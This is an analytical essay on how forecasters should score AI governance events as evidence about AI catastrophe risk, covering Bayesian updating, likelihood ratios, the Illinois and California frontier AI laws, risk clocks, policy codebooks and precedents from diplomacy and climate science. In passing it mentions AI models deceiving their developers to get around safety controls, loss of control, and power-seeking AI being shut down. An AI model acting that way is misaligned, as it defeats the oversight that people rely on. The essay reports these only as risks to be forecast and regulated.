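# How governance developments should be scored as evidence in forecasts of AI risk

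## What makes a governance event evidence about AI risk?

A forecast of AI risk estimates the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a particular disaster by a particular date. People who argue about AI risk often leave out the disaster, the date or the probability. In a fairly exact example, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked experts for the probability that the human population falls below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Their average answer was 17%. Estimates vary widely between groups. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that domain experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track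 records, gave 0.12%.

Anyone who holds an estimate of AI risk has to decide whether and how to change it when a law passes or a company drops a safety promise. A governance event is a dated act by a government, regulator, court or company that changes, or claims to change, what AI developers may or must do. Forecasters care about these events because they may show something about constraints, meaning anything that makes a dangerous way of developing or deploying AI less likely, whether by prohibition, cost, inspection or a developer's own practice. A new rule often makes the world safer and so should lower the estimate, but forecasters still have to decide by how much, and in some cases the estimate should rise instead. A scoring rubric is a set of written rules meant to settle both the direction and the size of an event's effect before anyone uses the event to change a forecast.

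Most of the events that a rubric has to handle belong to one of four types.

A binding law is a rule that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The governor of Illinois signed one, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and requires the largest to pay for an independent safety audit every year. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

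A regulator action is a public authority's use of its powers, such as an information request, investigation, order or fine. If the Illinois Attorney General sues a developer under the new law for concealing a serious incident, the lawsuit will be a regulator action.

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no authority can enforce as such. OpenAI made one when it released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. OpenAI designed the framework to align with the requirements of Illinois, California and New York, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

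A non-binding accord is a joint statement or agreement between governments, or between a government and companies, with no legal penalty for breaking it. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and other governments agreed to at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023.

### Changing the risk and revealing it

There are two separate reasons why any of these events might move a forecast, and people tend to run them together.

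One way a governance event can be evidence about AI risk is by changing that risk. Suppose an auditor working under Illinois law finds that a developer skipped tests required by its own policy. The developer then runs the tests and discovers a problem, so the law has made a disaster less likely.

A governance event can also be evidence because it reveals something that was already true. The Illinois House passed the state's AI regulation bill unanimously, which suggests that legislators of both parties take the danger seriously and might vote for stronger measures later. Less comfortingly, the vote could also mean that the danger has grown and legislators have noticed. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes the governor as saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but have been unwilling to. On that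 account, the signing is partly a result of federal inaction, though it adds little evidence of that inaction, since everyone could already see that Congress had not acted.

Economists met this problem in central banking. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, standard models imply that growth should slow. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) found in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* that forecasts of output growth rise instead. They attribute this to people revising their beliefs about the underlying economy, as well as about monetary policy, after the announcement. A rate increase can therefore be evidence of stronger growth even though it may well restrain growth.

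A similar argument has run for years among people interested in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a scheme for making decisions by comparing what such markets predict under each option. Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the markets measure the wrong thing. One of the examples is a market on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, but also that a president who gives such an order is probably inclined to take other risks. The price would therefore mix the effect of the order with what the order reveals about him. Hanson made a narrower version of the point in 2013, as Dynomight acknowledges, when he noted that a decision can reveal information that decision-makers have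 and traders lack.

An event can be evidence about a risk even if it has no effect on that risk. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives a toy case with seven equally likely states of the world, two presidential candidates, and a foreign dictator who may or may not lose power before he can launch a nuclear attack. The attack happens in two of the seven states whoever becomes president, but one candidate tends to win in the states where the dictator survives. Someone who learns that she won should therefore put the chance of an attack at 1/3, or at 1/4 if her opponent won. Someone with the power to pick the winner faces a 2/7 chance either way, and so has no reason to prefer one candidate.

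The same structure applies to a safety law, where the two reasons can move the forecast in opposite directions. In an invented example, there is a one-in-three chance that AI systems have been behaving badly in ways that legislators hear about in private briefings but the public does not. Without a law, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the systems have been behaving badly and 5% if they have not. The law would cut either risk by a fifth, to 16% or 4%. The chance that legislators pass it is 90% if they have heard of bad behavior and 30% if they have not.

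When the law passes, an outside forecaster who reads the news thinks it 60% likely that the bad behaviour is real, because that is usually why such laws pass. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 8.6% to 11.2%, whereas it would have fallen to 6% if the law had failed. She is right to raise her forecast, even though the law reduces the risk whether or not the behaviour is real.

A legislator would be badly mistaken to read those figures as a reason to vote no. She needs to compare the risk if the legislature enacts the law with the risk if it doesn't, holding the hidden facts the same. Averaged over the two possibilities, the risk is 8% with the law and 10% without it, so the law is worth having. Other people may learn from her vote what she heard in the briefing, but she already knows it. So a policymaker choosing a law needs only the first reason, the change in risk, while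 a forecaster watching from outside needs both. Statisticians mark the difference by writing P(A|B) for the probability of A once somebody observes B, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A if somebody brings B about.

Hanson doesn't accept all of this. In his reply to Dynomight, he argued only that the bets and the decision they inform should be based on the same probability, and took no position on which of the two a decision-maker should want. That dispute is about how to run a market for decisions, so it doesn't affect the forecaster, who isn't choosing anything.

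*Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper on when data can settle questions of cause and effect, gives upper and lower limits on how well a pending policy would work. These limits hold only if the causes that shape the outcome stay the same until the policy takes effect. That is a strong assumption in AI, where Illinois signed its law in July 2026 but the audits don't start until January 2028.

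McCaslin and colleagues asked people how their forecasts would change if various events happened. They didn't limit the answers to causal links or ask whether the links were causal. The resulting figures are suitable for forecasting, but they could badly mislead anyone who reads them as estimates of what a policy would achieve.

### How far an event should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

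odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if catastrophe is not coming. A ratio below 1 lowers the forecast, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The forecast before the event is called the prior, and the forecast after it is called the posterior. The ratio includes both how the event changes the risk and what it reveals about the risk, which is what a forecaster wants.

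Suppose a forecaster has a prior of 10%. A bill is before the legislature, and she gives it an 80% chance of passing. She decides that her forecast would be 9% if it passed.

These numbers also determine her forecast if the bill fails, because her two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of passage and failure, must average to the 10% she holds today. Passage contributes 0.8 × 9% = 7.2%, so failure must contribute the remaining 2.8%. Since failure has a one-in-five chance, her forecast in that case must be 2.8% ÷ 0.2 = 14%. If 14% seems absurd to her, one of her other numbers is wrong, and she should work out which.

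Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* named the requirement that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by probability, must equal the prior. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives an equivalent form that is useful for checking forecasts, in which the size of the upward move times its probability must equal the size of the downward move times its probability. Here, passage has a probability of 0.8 and lowers the forecast by 1 point, while failure has a probability of 0.2 and raises it by 4 points, so both products are 0.8.

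The likelihood ratios follow from the same figures. If catastrophe is coming, the bill passes with probability 0.8 × 0.09 ÷ 0.10, which is 72%. If it is not coming, the bill passes with probability 0.8 × 0.91 ÷ 0.90, or about 81%. The likelihood ratio for passage is therefore roughly 0.89. The corresponding probabilities of failure are 28% and about 19%, which give a ratio of about 1.47.

Recording these ratios works better in a rubric than recording percentage points, because people start from very different probabilities. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% cannot subtract one percentage point. Multiplying her odds by 0.89 brings her to about 0.107%, while the same ratio brings a worried expert from 20% to about 18.2%. The two may still disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely because the technology will disappoint has little reason to think a safety law matters much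 in either direction. But that disagreement is about the event, and they can discuss it without also arguing about the prior.

The averaging rule also helps expose a mistake that the two reasons for updating make tempting. Yudkowsky retells an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that the courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches were thought to feign virtue. Commentary on AI policy can make the same mistake by treating a law's passage as a sign of how frightened insiders have become and its failure as a sign that nobody is in charge. Either reading might be fair on its own, but a forecaster can't raise the same forecast for both results, because both posteriors would then be above the prior and could not average to it. She has to decide before the vote which result would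 raise her forecast.

A related check, from Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), is that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance of their probability growing x times larger. So a forecaster at 10% who says a bill's defeat would move her to 30% must think defeat is at most one-third likely. If she thinks it has a 50% chance, she should either be above 10% already or expect to react less.

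### Only the unexpected part counts

The forecaster in the example thought her estimate would very likely go down, and that is allowed. Carlsmith calls it a common misconception that a careful reasoner can never predict the direction of her next update. In his example, a coming AI model has an 80% chance of turning out frighteningly capable. He puts the probability of doom at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, so his estimate is 42% today and will probably rise to 50%. But the forecaster can't predict a change on average, since a likely small move one way has to balance an unlikely large move the other way.

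For governance events this means that an expected law does little to a forecast when it arrives, and a good deal when it doesn't. The arithmetic is simple. The two possible forecasts in the example, 9% and 14%, are 5 points apart. When the bill passes, the forecast falls by those 5 points times the probability that it would fail. When it fails, the forecast rises by 5 points times the probability that it would pass. If the 9% and the 14% stay where they are and only the bill's prospects vary, the moves come out like this:

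| Chance of passage | Forecast before the vote | Move if it passes | Move if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | −4 points | +1 point |
| 50% | 11.5% | −2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 80% | 10% | −1 point | +4 points |
| 95% | 9.25% | −0.25 points | +4.75 points |

The text of the law is identical in every row, and its passage is worth sixteen times as much in the top row as in the bottom one. A rubric that awards a fixed score for "frontier safety law enacted" can't be right in more than one of them. It has to score the difference between what happened and what the forecaster expected, which means that somebody must write the expectation down beforehand. (In practice the 9% and the 14% might not stay put. A law that passes against the odds probably reveals more about the legislators than one that everybody saw coming.)

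Illinois shows how early the news can arrive. California and New York had already enacted similar laws in late 2025. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, the Senate passed it in May with almost no opposition, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq. By the time the governor signed it in July, there was little left to learn. In the terms of the example, a forecaster who went from 80% to 95% on the bill after the legislature voted should have moved her risk estimate from 10% to 9.25% then, leaving a quarter of a point for the signature. If she had also taken off a full point in July, she would have counted the same information twice.

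Evidence from financial markets suggests that investors usually anticipate regulation before it is formally announced. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined share prices around the dates when the press reported the formal announcements of twenty major changes in American regulation since 1887. The tests had surprisingly little power to detect the regulations' effects, which Binder explains by investors having generally anticipated the announcements. The weak results therefore don't show that the regulations had no effect on the companies. Similarly, a forecast may barely change when an AI law takes effect even if the law considerably reduces the risk, because the forecaster had already counted most of the reduction.

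The surprise is sometimes in what a bill contains rather than in whether it passes. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. A forecaster who expected a copy of the California law would have learned little from the bill's passage. She would have learned something from the audit requirement, at the point when she first thought it likely to survive. If a late amendment had removed the audits, that would have been bad news, even as headlines reported a new safety law.

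### Evidence about which catastrophe?

A governance event is evidence only if it bears on the outcome being forecast, and many AI laws barely do. A law that punishes people for making deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, could matter a lot to a forecast about fraud, harassment or election deception. For a forecast about loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody manages to stop them, the law's likelihood ratio is close to 1, because it doesn't affect how companies train their most capable models or what they must do when one misbehaves. Its passage might still provide a little evidence, for instance by showing that a divided legislature can agree on AI at all, but legislators can outlaw fake pornography without considering loss of control.

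California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents including loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Reporting may not do much to prevent a catastrophe, but the law is at least aimed at that outcome. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is much broader in one sense, since it covers businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) treats it as part of a separate track of regulation. If a tracker files both under "comprehensive state AI law", someone forecasting extinction can't tell from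 it that only the California law is relevant to her question.

The forecast's end date matters in the same way. Illinois's audits and incident reports begin on January 1, 2028. That delay is trivial for a forecast that runs to 2100. For a forecast of catastrophe before the end of 2027, the audits can change the risk only if developers start preparing early, and nearly all of the law's value as evidence comes from what its passage reveals.

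## How do existing rubrics and trackers classify governance events?

A forecaster scoring the Illinois law can consult several published schemes for rating AI governance. None of them assigns a likelihood ratio to a dated event, and most rate legal texts, countries or the general state of the world rather than events. They are still useful because their designers had to settle questions that a rubric for forecasters must also settle, such as whether "should" counts for less than "must" and whether a law counts before anyone enforces it.

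The schemes differ in what they rate, whether legal force and enforcement affect the score, and whether the score shows if an event raises or lowers risk. Most schemes don't show this. For example, a database can record that Kenya has an AI bill without indicating whether the bill makes a disaster less likely.

### Risk clocks

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* is the closest thing to a continually updated overall judgment of AI risk. IMD, a Swiss business school, modelled it on the Doomsday Clock. Midnight represents the point at which AI systems operating without human oversight could significantly harm humanity, and the scale starts 60 minutes earlier, at 11 p.m.

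IMD's researchers assess AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without human input) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). They treat regulation as a restraint on all three rather than as a fourth dimension. Michael Wade, who directs the research centre behind the clock, says effective rules could slow the clock's hand or even reverse it. The researchers also follow companies' safety policies and voluntary guidelines, since legislators sometimes turn guidelines into law. They assess voluntary guidelines differently from formal rules but publish no figure for the difference.

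The clock has had five settings so far:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Governance developments that IMD cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Regulators struggling to keep pace |
| December 2024 | 26 | Veto of a California safety bill, and expected US deregulation |
| February 2025 | 24 | US deregulation, and companies putting commercial release ahead of safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | US AI Action Plan, which put acceleration ahead of caution |
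| March 2026 | 18 | US military AI strategy and pressure on companies to remove safeguards, against the start of EU enforcement |

At the launch, IMD (2024) called the risk serious but said it was not too late to act. When the hand first moved, three months later, IMD (2024) discussed the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and "kill switches" for advanced models. IMD (2025) explained the next two moves, and IMD (2026) announced the latest one in March, before Illinois signed its law. Advances in the technology account for much of each move, and IMD lists governance developments alongside new models, AI agents and weapons.

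IMD's clock has never moved back, so its record doesn't show how much a good law affects it. The closest case is its latest move, a two-minute advance made after the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with substantial penalties. The Act may have prevented a larger advance or made no difference, but an outsider can't tell which because IMD doesn't publish its weights.

IMD's clock may also have counted American deregulation twice, in its moves of December 2024 and February 2025. In December, IMD expected the incoming Trump administration to dismantle President Biden's executive order on AI, and cited this as part of the worsening picture. In February it cited American deregulation again. If the three-minute move in December already included the expected repeal, the February move should have covered only what went beyond expectations. IMD may have made that allowance, but its published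 reasons don't show it. IMD's summary of the clock's first year had no column for governance, so it listed deregulation under "execution", beside AI weapons.

A forecaster can use the clock as a list of events that one group of experts thought important, with a direction attached to some of them, but it doesn't show how much each event should change a forecast. IMD describes the clock as a signal of trends and doesn't claim to predict anything, so a minute has no equivalent in probability. The move from 29 minutes to 18 cut the remaining time by 38%, but that doesn't justify raising a risk estimate by 38%.

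The Doomsday Clock provides even less information for scoring governance events. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, four seconds closer than the year before. Its concerns included AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. In the accompanying statement, the Bulletin's board criticised the Trump administration for revoking the earlier executive order on AI safety. The board sets the clock by discussion and publishes its reasons without weights, so readers can't work out how much of the four-second change was due to AI, let alone to the order's revocation.

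### Codebooks for legal texts

A codebook is a set of written instructions for sorting material into categories. Its rules are public, so two people can apply them to the same law and see where they disagree, which they can't do with the clocks.

The most detailed recent example for AI comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They examined 101 documents, including laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, from places that host no frontier developer, such as the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. From these they extracted 382 provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. A provision is usually one section of a document. Each received a code for the kind of obligation it contains:

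| Obligation type | What it covers | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | A requirement | 94 | 25% |
| Must (standing mandate) | A public body's continuing duty to do something itself | 27 | 7% |
| Prohibit | "Shall not" and similar wording | 64 | 17% |
| Report | A duty to notify somebody | 9 | 2% |
| Should (enforceable) | A recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
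| Should (non-enforceable) | A recommendation from a body without them | 126 | 33% |
| May | A permission or discretion | 7 | 2% |

A recommendation that uses the word "should" can fall into either of two categories, depending on who issued it. The public can ignore a ministry's advice to test AI systems, but a bank that ignores the same advice from its licensing regulator can expect the regulator to raise the matter at their next meeting. Fifteen of the 55 enforceable recommendations come from financial authorities, although none of the study's five financial documents is a statute.

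That category may still be too generous. A forecaster who relied on the first code would credit 55 recommendations with some force, but Schwab and her co-authors also recorded what backs each recommendation and found an enforcement route for only 32. The counts can differ because a regulator can have general powers without attaching them to a particular piece of advice.

The word "must" is also an unreliable guide to whether a provision is binding, because most of the 94 requirements are in documents that aren't binding law. Kenya's AI bill, for example, would impose duties on AI providers, but parliament has not passed it. The study therefore records a document's legal status separately from the force of its wording. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are legally binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

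A rubric for events would benefit from coding wording and legal status separately. The Illinois audit requirement would be coded as a "must" in a binding statute, while the same sentence in a bill would be coded as a "must" that is not yet law. OpenAI's framework would get no code, because Schwab and colleagues exclude voluntary company commitments, reasoning that companies have no mandate to govern. They also exclude court judgments and everything enacted in the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Their coding rules are therefore more useful for forecasting catastrophe than their database, which mostly covers countries that cannot regulate those companies directly.

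The database doesn't record the direction of change, but a forecaster could work it out by coding a jurisdiction before and after an event. If Kenya's parliament passed its bill, for example, she would need to score the move of several requirements from a proposal into binding law. She could use the codes to identify the kind of change, but not to measure how much safer it made anyone.

### Tiers for countries

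The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates countries rather than events. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its report assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI, using public evidence up to August 31, 2026. Each country is placed in one of five tiers (D, C, B, A or S, from lowest to highest) on each of 22 indicators, which cover matters such as laws, safety research and incident response.

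On the indicator for laws, policies and ethical rules, for example, a country reaches tier C with a national AI strategy and a set of ethical principles. Tier B requires dedicated legislation or rules, though a bill before the legislature is enough. Tier A also requires some regulatory action, such as an investigation of a particular AI product. For tier S, the country must have the strategy and principles, a law in force that imposes duties across sectors, obligations for general-purpose or similar models, and rules on AI-generated content. An authority must also have issued a penalty, ban or other decision about a specific product.

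The assessors state that adopting a rule is not the same as implementing it, and they want a record of someone having acted. A law would move a country from C to B, and the first investigation would move it to A. The scheme therefore treats enforcement as information beyond the law's adoption, which is sound as a general idea.

Under the published conditions, a country could reach A with an AI bill that has not passed and one regulatory meeting about an AI product. The report describes A and S together as "relatively stable arrangements", which seems a poor description of such a country. Decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities also count as regulatory action. An order against a chatbot for mishandling personal data might therefore meet the last condition for the top tier, though it has almost no bearing on loss of control.

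Tiers also miss many changes. Because state and provincial rules can count, a second state's AI law adds nothing to this indicator if the first has already met the condition. The Illinois audit requirement, though new, would not change the indicator after California's law. Enforcement records go back to January 2024, so a decision from that spring still supports a country's tier in August 2026 even if its regulator has done nothing in the two years since, which a forecaster would want to know.

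The World Internet Conference's results suggest where to look for evidence. It put 16 of the 24 countries in the top two tiers for setting standards, but only six for reporting AI incidents and five for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Countries have got further with writing rules than with building the means to notice problems and stop them, though the assessors warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that it is absent. They assign no weights and don't combine the tiers into country scores or rankings. This is sensible because there is no obvious way to decide how many standards bodies should count as much as one working system for reporting incidents.

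### Good text and weak effect

A simpler way to compare documents is to score each one from 0 to 3 for every risk on a list, which makes the scores easy to average. A document gets 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it mentions the risk, 2 if it contains specific provisions and 3 if it also provides for enforcement.

The averages accurately measure how much of a subject each document covers, but they can be misleading when read as measures of protection. Suppose that "alignment and control", the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, is divided into four risks. A company's safety framework has specific provisions on all four, so it scores 2 on each and averages 2. A binding law sets penalties for one risk, mentions another and doesn't cover the other two, so it scores 3, 1, 0 and 0 and averages 1. The framework's average is twice the law's, although the company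 can rewrite the framework next month and only the law can be enforced.

A document's effect depends on what people do in response to it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a set of rules would cut it to 8% with full compliance and leave it unchanged otherwise. Her estimate with the rules in place is 8.2% if she gives full compliance a 90% chance, and 9.6% if she gives it a 20% chance. A rubric that scores only the text would give the rules the same mark in both cases.

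Schwab and her co-authors acknowledge this limit in their own work, which covers what documents require but not what happens afterwards. Some of their findings give reason to expect a gap between requirements and practice. Nearly 70% of the absolute prohibitions they found specify no means of detecting a breach. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI models, but only the European AI Office has powers to act on what it finds.

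Non-binding text can also have more force than its legal status suggests. The study lists no binding law for Japan, but an expert on the country told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through government purchasing. In the United Arab Emirates, a central bank guidance note is formally only advice, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Chilean expert said that companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation that commercial chatbots identify themselves as AI, but later complied. A rubric that gave no credit to non-binding text would have missed all three effects. The researchers learned about them from experts because the documents don't show them.

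A high mark can even hide bad news, since a company may write its most detailed safety policy because its newest model frightened the people who tested it.

### Two precedents outside AI

Joshua Goldstein's 1992 paper, *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, scores governments' actions toward one another by whether they are conflictual or cooperative, and how strongly. The WEIS data sort news reports of these actions into 61 types of event. Goldstein asked a panel of international relations scholars to rate each type and used their average ratings as weights. The weights run from −10 for a military attack to +8.3 for giving military assistance.

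The panel gave promises considerable credit. It scored a promise of material support at +5.2, about 70% of the +7.4 it gave to actually extending economic aid. It scored agreeing to some future action at +3.0 and a substantive agreement at +6.5. Someone scoring AI governance could also rank actions above promises without using the same ratios, which reflect what a few scholars thought about diplomacy more than thirty years ago.

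Goldstein's scale also shows the problems with fixed weights. Every event of a type gets the same score. According to the documentation for GDELT, a large database of events taken from the news, a riot of ten people scores the same as a riot of 10,000. Adding scores together is worse, because two promises of material support total +10.4 and outweigh a military attack. The weights also measure only how hostile or friendly an act is, so a researcher who wants the probability of war has to compare the scores with past wars. Forecasters of AI risk can't make the same comparison because there have been no AI catastrophes.

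The other precedent comes from climate science, where modellers estimate emissions and warming first under the policies governments already have in force, and then on the assumption that governments also keep their pledges. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their national pledges.

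Rogelj and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, assessed 35 government targets for reaching net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Such targets are often decades away. The researchers asked whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for reaching it, and whether existing policies already put emissions on a downward path. They had little confidence in about 90% of the targets. Their median projection of warming by 2100 was 2.6°C if governments did no more than their current policies and 1.7°C if every government met its net-zero target, a difference of 0.9°C that depends on how far the pledges are believed.

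Those tests would transfer fairly well to AI, and rubrics for company promises need some version of them. Someone assessing a developer's promise to withhold dangerous models could ask whether any law backs it, whether the company has published a procedure for deciding when to withhold a model, and whether it has already delayed a release.

A forecaster could also copy the habit of keeping separate projections. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% given only the rules in force, and at 8% if the main developers keep all their safety promises as well. She gives the promises a one-in-four chance of holding, and treats them as worthless if they don't hold. Her overall estimate is then 9.5%. If the developers later abandon the promises, it should rise by half a point, to 10%. Someone who had taken the promises at face value would have to raise hers by two points. (Both might need to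 go further if the decision revealed something about the developers or their models.)

The climate approach only partly transfers to AI. Climate policies and pledges can both be converted into tonnes of emissions, and physical models can then estimate the resulting degrees of warming. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so the 10% and the 8% are judgements. Separating them makes the forecaster's assumptions easier to inspect, but doesn't make either number more accurate.

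A forecaster has to get the size of an update from another source, for instance the conditional forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues collected. She also has to supply what she expected beforehand, because these scoring schemes don't adjust for surprise. In the table, "direction" means that the score itself indicates more or less danger, conflict or warming.

| Scheme | What it rates | Direction | Legal force | Enforcement | Weights |
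|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Clock (IMD) | The state of AI risk, revised every few months | Yes | Counts, by an undisclosed amount | Counts, by an undisclosed amount | Not published |
| Doomsday Clock | All global dangers together | Yes | No separate rule | No separate rule | Not published |
| Schwab and colleagues | Provisions in legal and policy texts | No | Recorded separately from wording | Powers on paper only | None |
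| World Internet Conference | Countries, on 22 indicators | No, only more or less ready | Counts towards a tier | Recorded action needed for the top tier on laws | None |
| Four-point text scale | Documents, risk by risk | No | Only through enforcement | Provisions on paper only | Equal steps from 0 to 3 |
| Goldstein scale | Types of event between governments | Yes | No separate rule | Aid given outranks aid promised | Published, −10 to +8.3 |
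| Rogelj and colleagues | National net-zero targets | Yes, in degrees of warming | One of three credibility tests | Plans and emission trends | Confidence ratings |

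## How far do forecasters say governance events would move them?

One way to estimate how much an event should change a forecast is to ask forecasters what would change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues did this for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They first interviewed 24 people for an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting competitions. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

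Careful answers to all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first went through the list at about a minute per question. The researchers chose 13 questions for closer work, partly based on this round. In the main survey, the same superforecasters had about 20 minutes for each question, while 11 experts answered three or six questions each. For every question, people gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of extinction if it did. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction beforehand was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The superforecasters later rated ten more questions, eight of them popular ones from forecasting websites.

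### What an answer is worth

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to a question to move her forecast, averaged over the possible answers. They measured each move with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome it comes to this, where "new" and "old" are the two forecasts and ln is the natural logarithm:

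size of move = new × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The value of information weights the two possible moves by their chances:

value of information = P(event) × size of move if it happens + P(no event) × size of move if it doesn't

The forecaster in the earlier example is at 10% and gives a bill an 80% chance of passing. She would go to 9% if it passed and 14% if it failed. The size of the move to 9% is about 0.0006, and that of the move to 14% is about 0.0080. The value of information is therefore 0.8 × 0.0006 + 0.2 × 0.0080, or about 0.0021. More than three-quarters of that comes from the bill's possible defeat, which she thinks is unlikely.

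A figure of 0.0021 means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most that any question could be worth to that person. The most valuable answer would tell her outright whether the catastrophe will happen. If P is her current forecast, that answer is worth:

maximum = P × ln(1 ÷ P) + (1 − P) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − P))

At 10% the maximum is 0.325, and the vote on the bill would achieve about 0.63% of that, which is the share of her uncertainty about catastrophe it would resolve. The share is small because the bill's defeat would move her from 10% to 14%, which still leaves her far from certain whether a catastrophe will happen.

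The percentage also depends on how uncertain the vote is. If the 9% and the 14% stay fixed, a bill with an even chance of passing scores 0.87% and one with a 95% chance scores only 0.20%. So the measure is good for choosing which bills to follow. It is much less useful for scoring a bill that has already passed, because it combines both possible results and doesn't show whether passage raised or lowered the risk. To score the event itself, a forecaster needs the likelihood ratio, or at least the relative risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given the event divided by the probability of catastrophe before the event was known.

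### The questions with governance in them

Only a few of the rated questions involve governance, and most of those also involve many other things. The percentages below are shares of the maximum value of information, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Event | Governance part | Superforecasters' relative risk | Superforecasters' share | Experts' relative risk | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
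| US limits on computing capacity by 2050 | All of it | – | 0.13% | – | – |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | The response | 23.2 | 6.34% | – | – |
| High AI investment with poor safety indicators by 2070 | Little attention to AI safety in Congress | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | A regulator may have forced them to | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
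| AI arms race by 2030 | Government spending and US–China research ties, on one of two routes to "yes" | 1.0 | 0.26% | 1.1 | 0.37% |

The question about limits on computing capacity is the clearest case, and it ranked 17th of the 23 that the superforecasters rated. The researchers took it from Metaculus, a forecasting website, because it was popular. Any legal cap on the hardware or computing capacity available to a company, project or person would count, even a weak one imposed by a local government, so someone could reasonably expect a "yes" to mean very little. Rules that restrain AI in other ways don't count, so the Illinois audit law wouldn't make the answer "yes".

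A score of 0.13% still leaves open how far the superforecasters would move. A forecaster at 0.25% would give the question that score if she thought limits had an even chance and would take her to about 0.22%. She would also give it that score if she thought limits had a 10% chance and would take her to about 0.16%. In the second case she thinks the limits matter a great deal but doesn't expect to see them. (Either forecaster could also think that limits would be a bad sign, and the score wouldn't show that either.)

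The superforecasters' average relative risk was highest in the survey, at 23.2, for a disaster with an ineffectual response. For a "yes", AI systems must kill more than a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it. A panel of experts must then judge, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the following three years by less than 10%.

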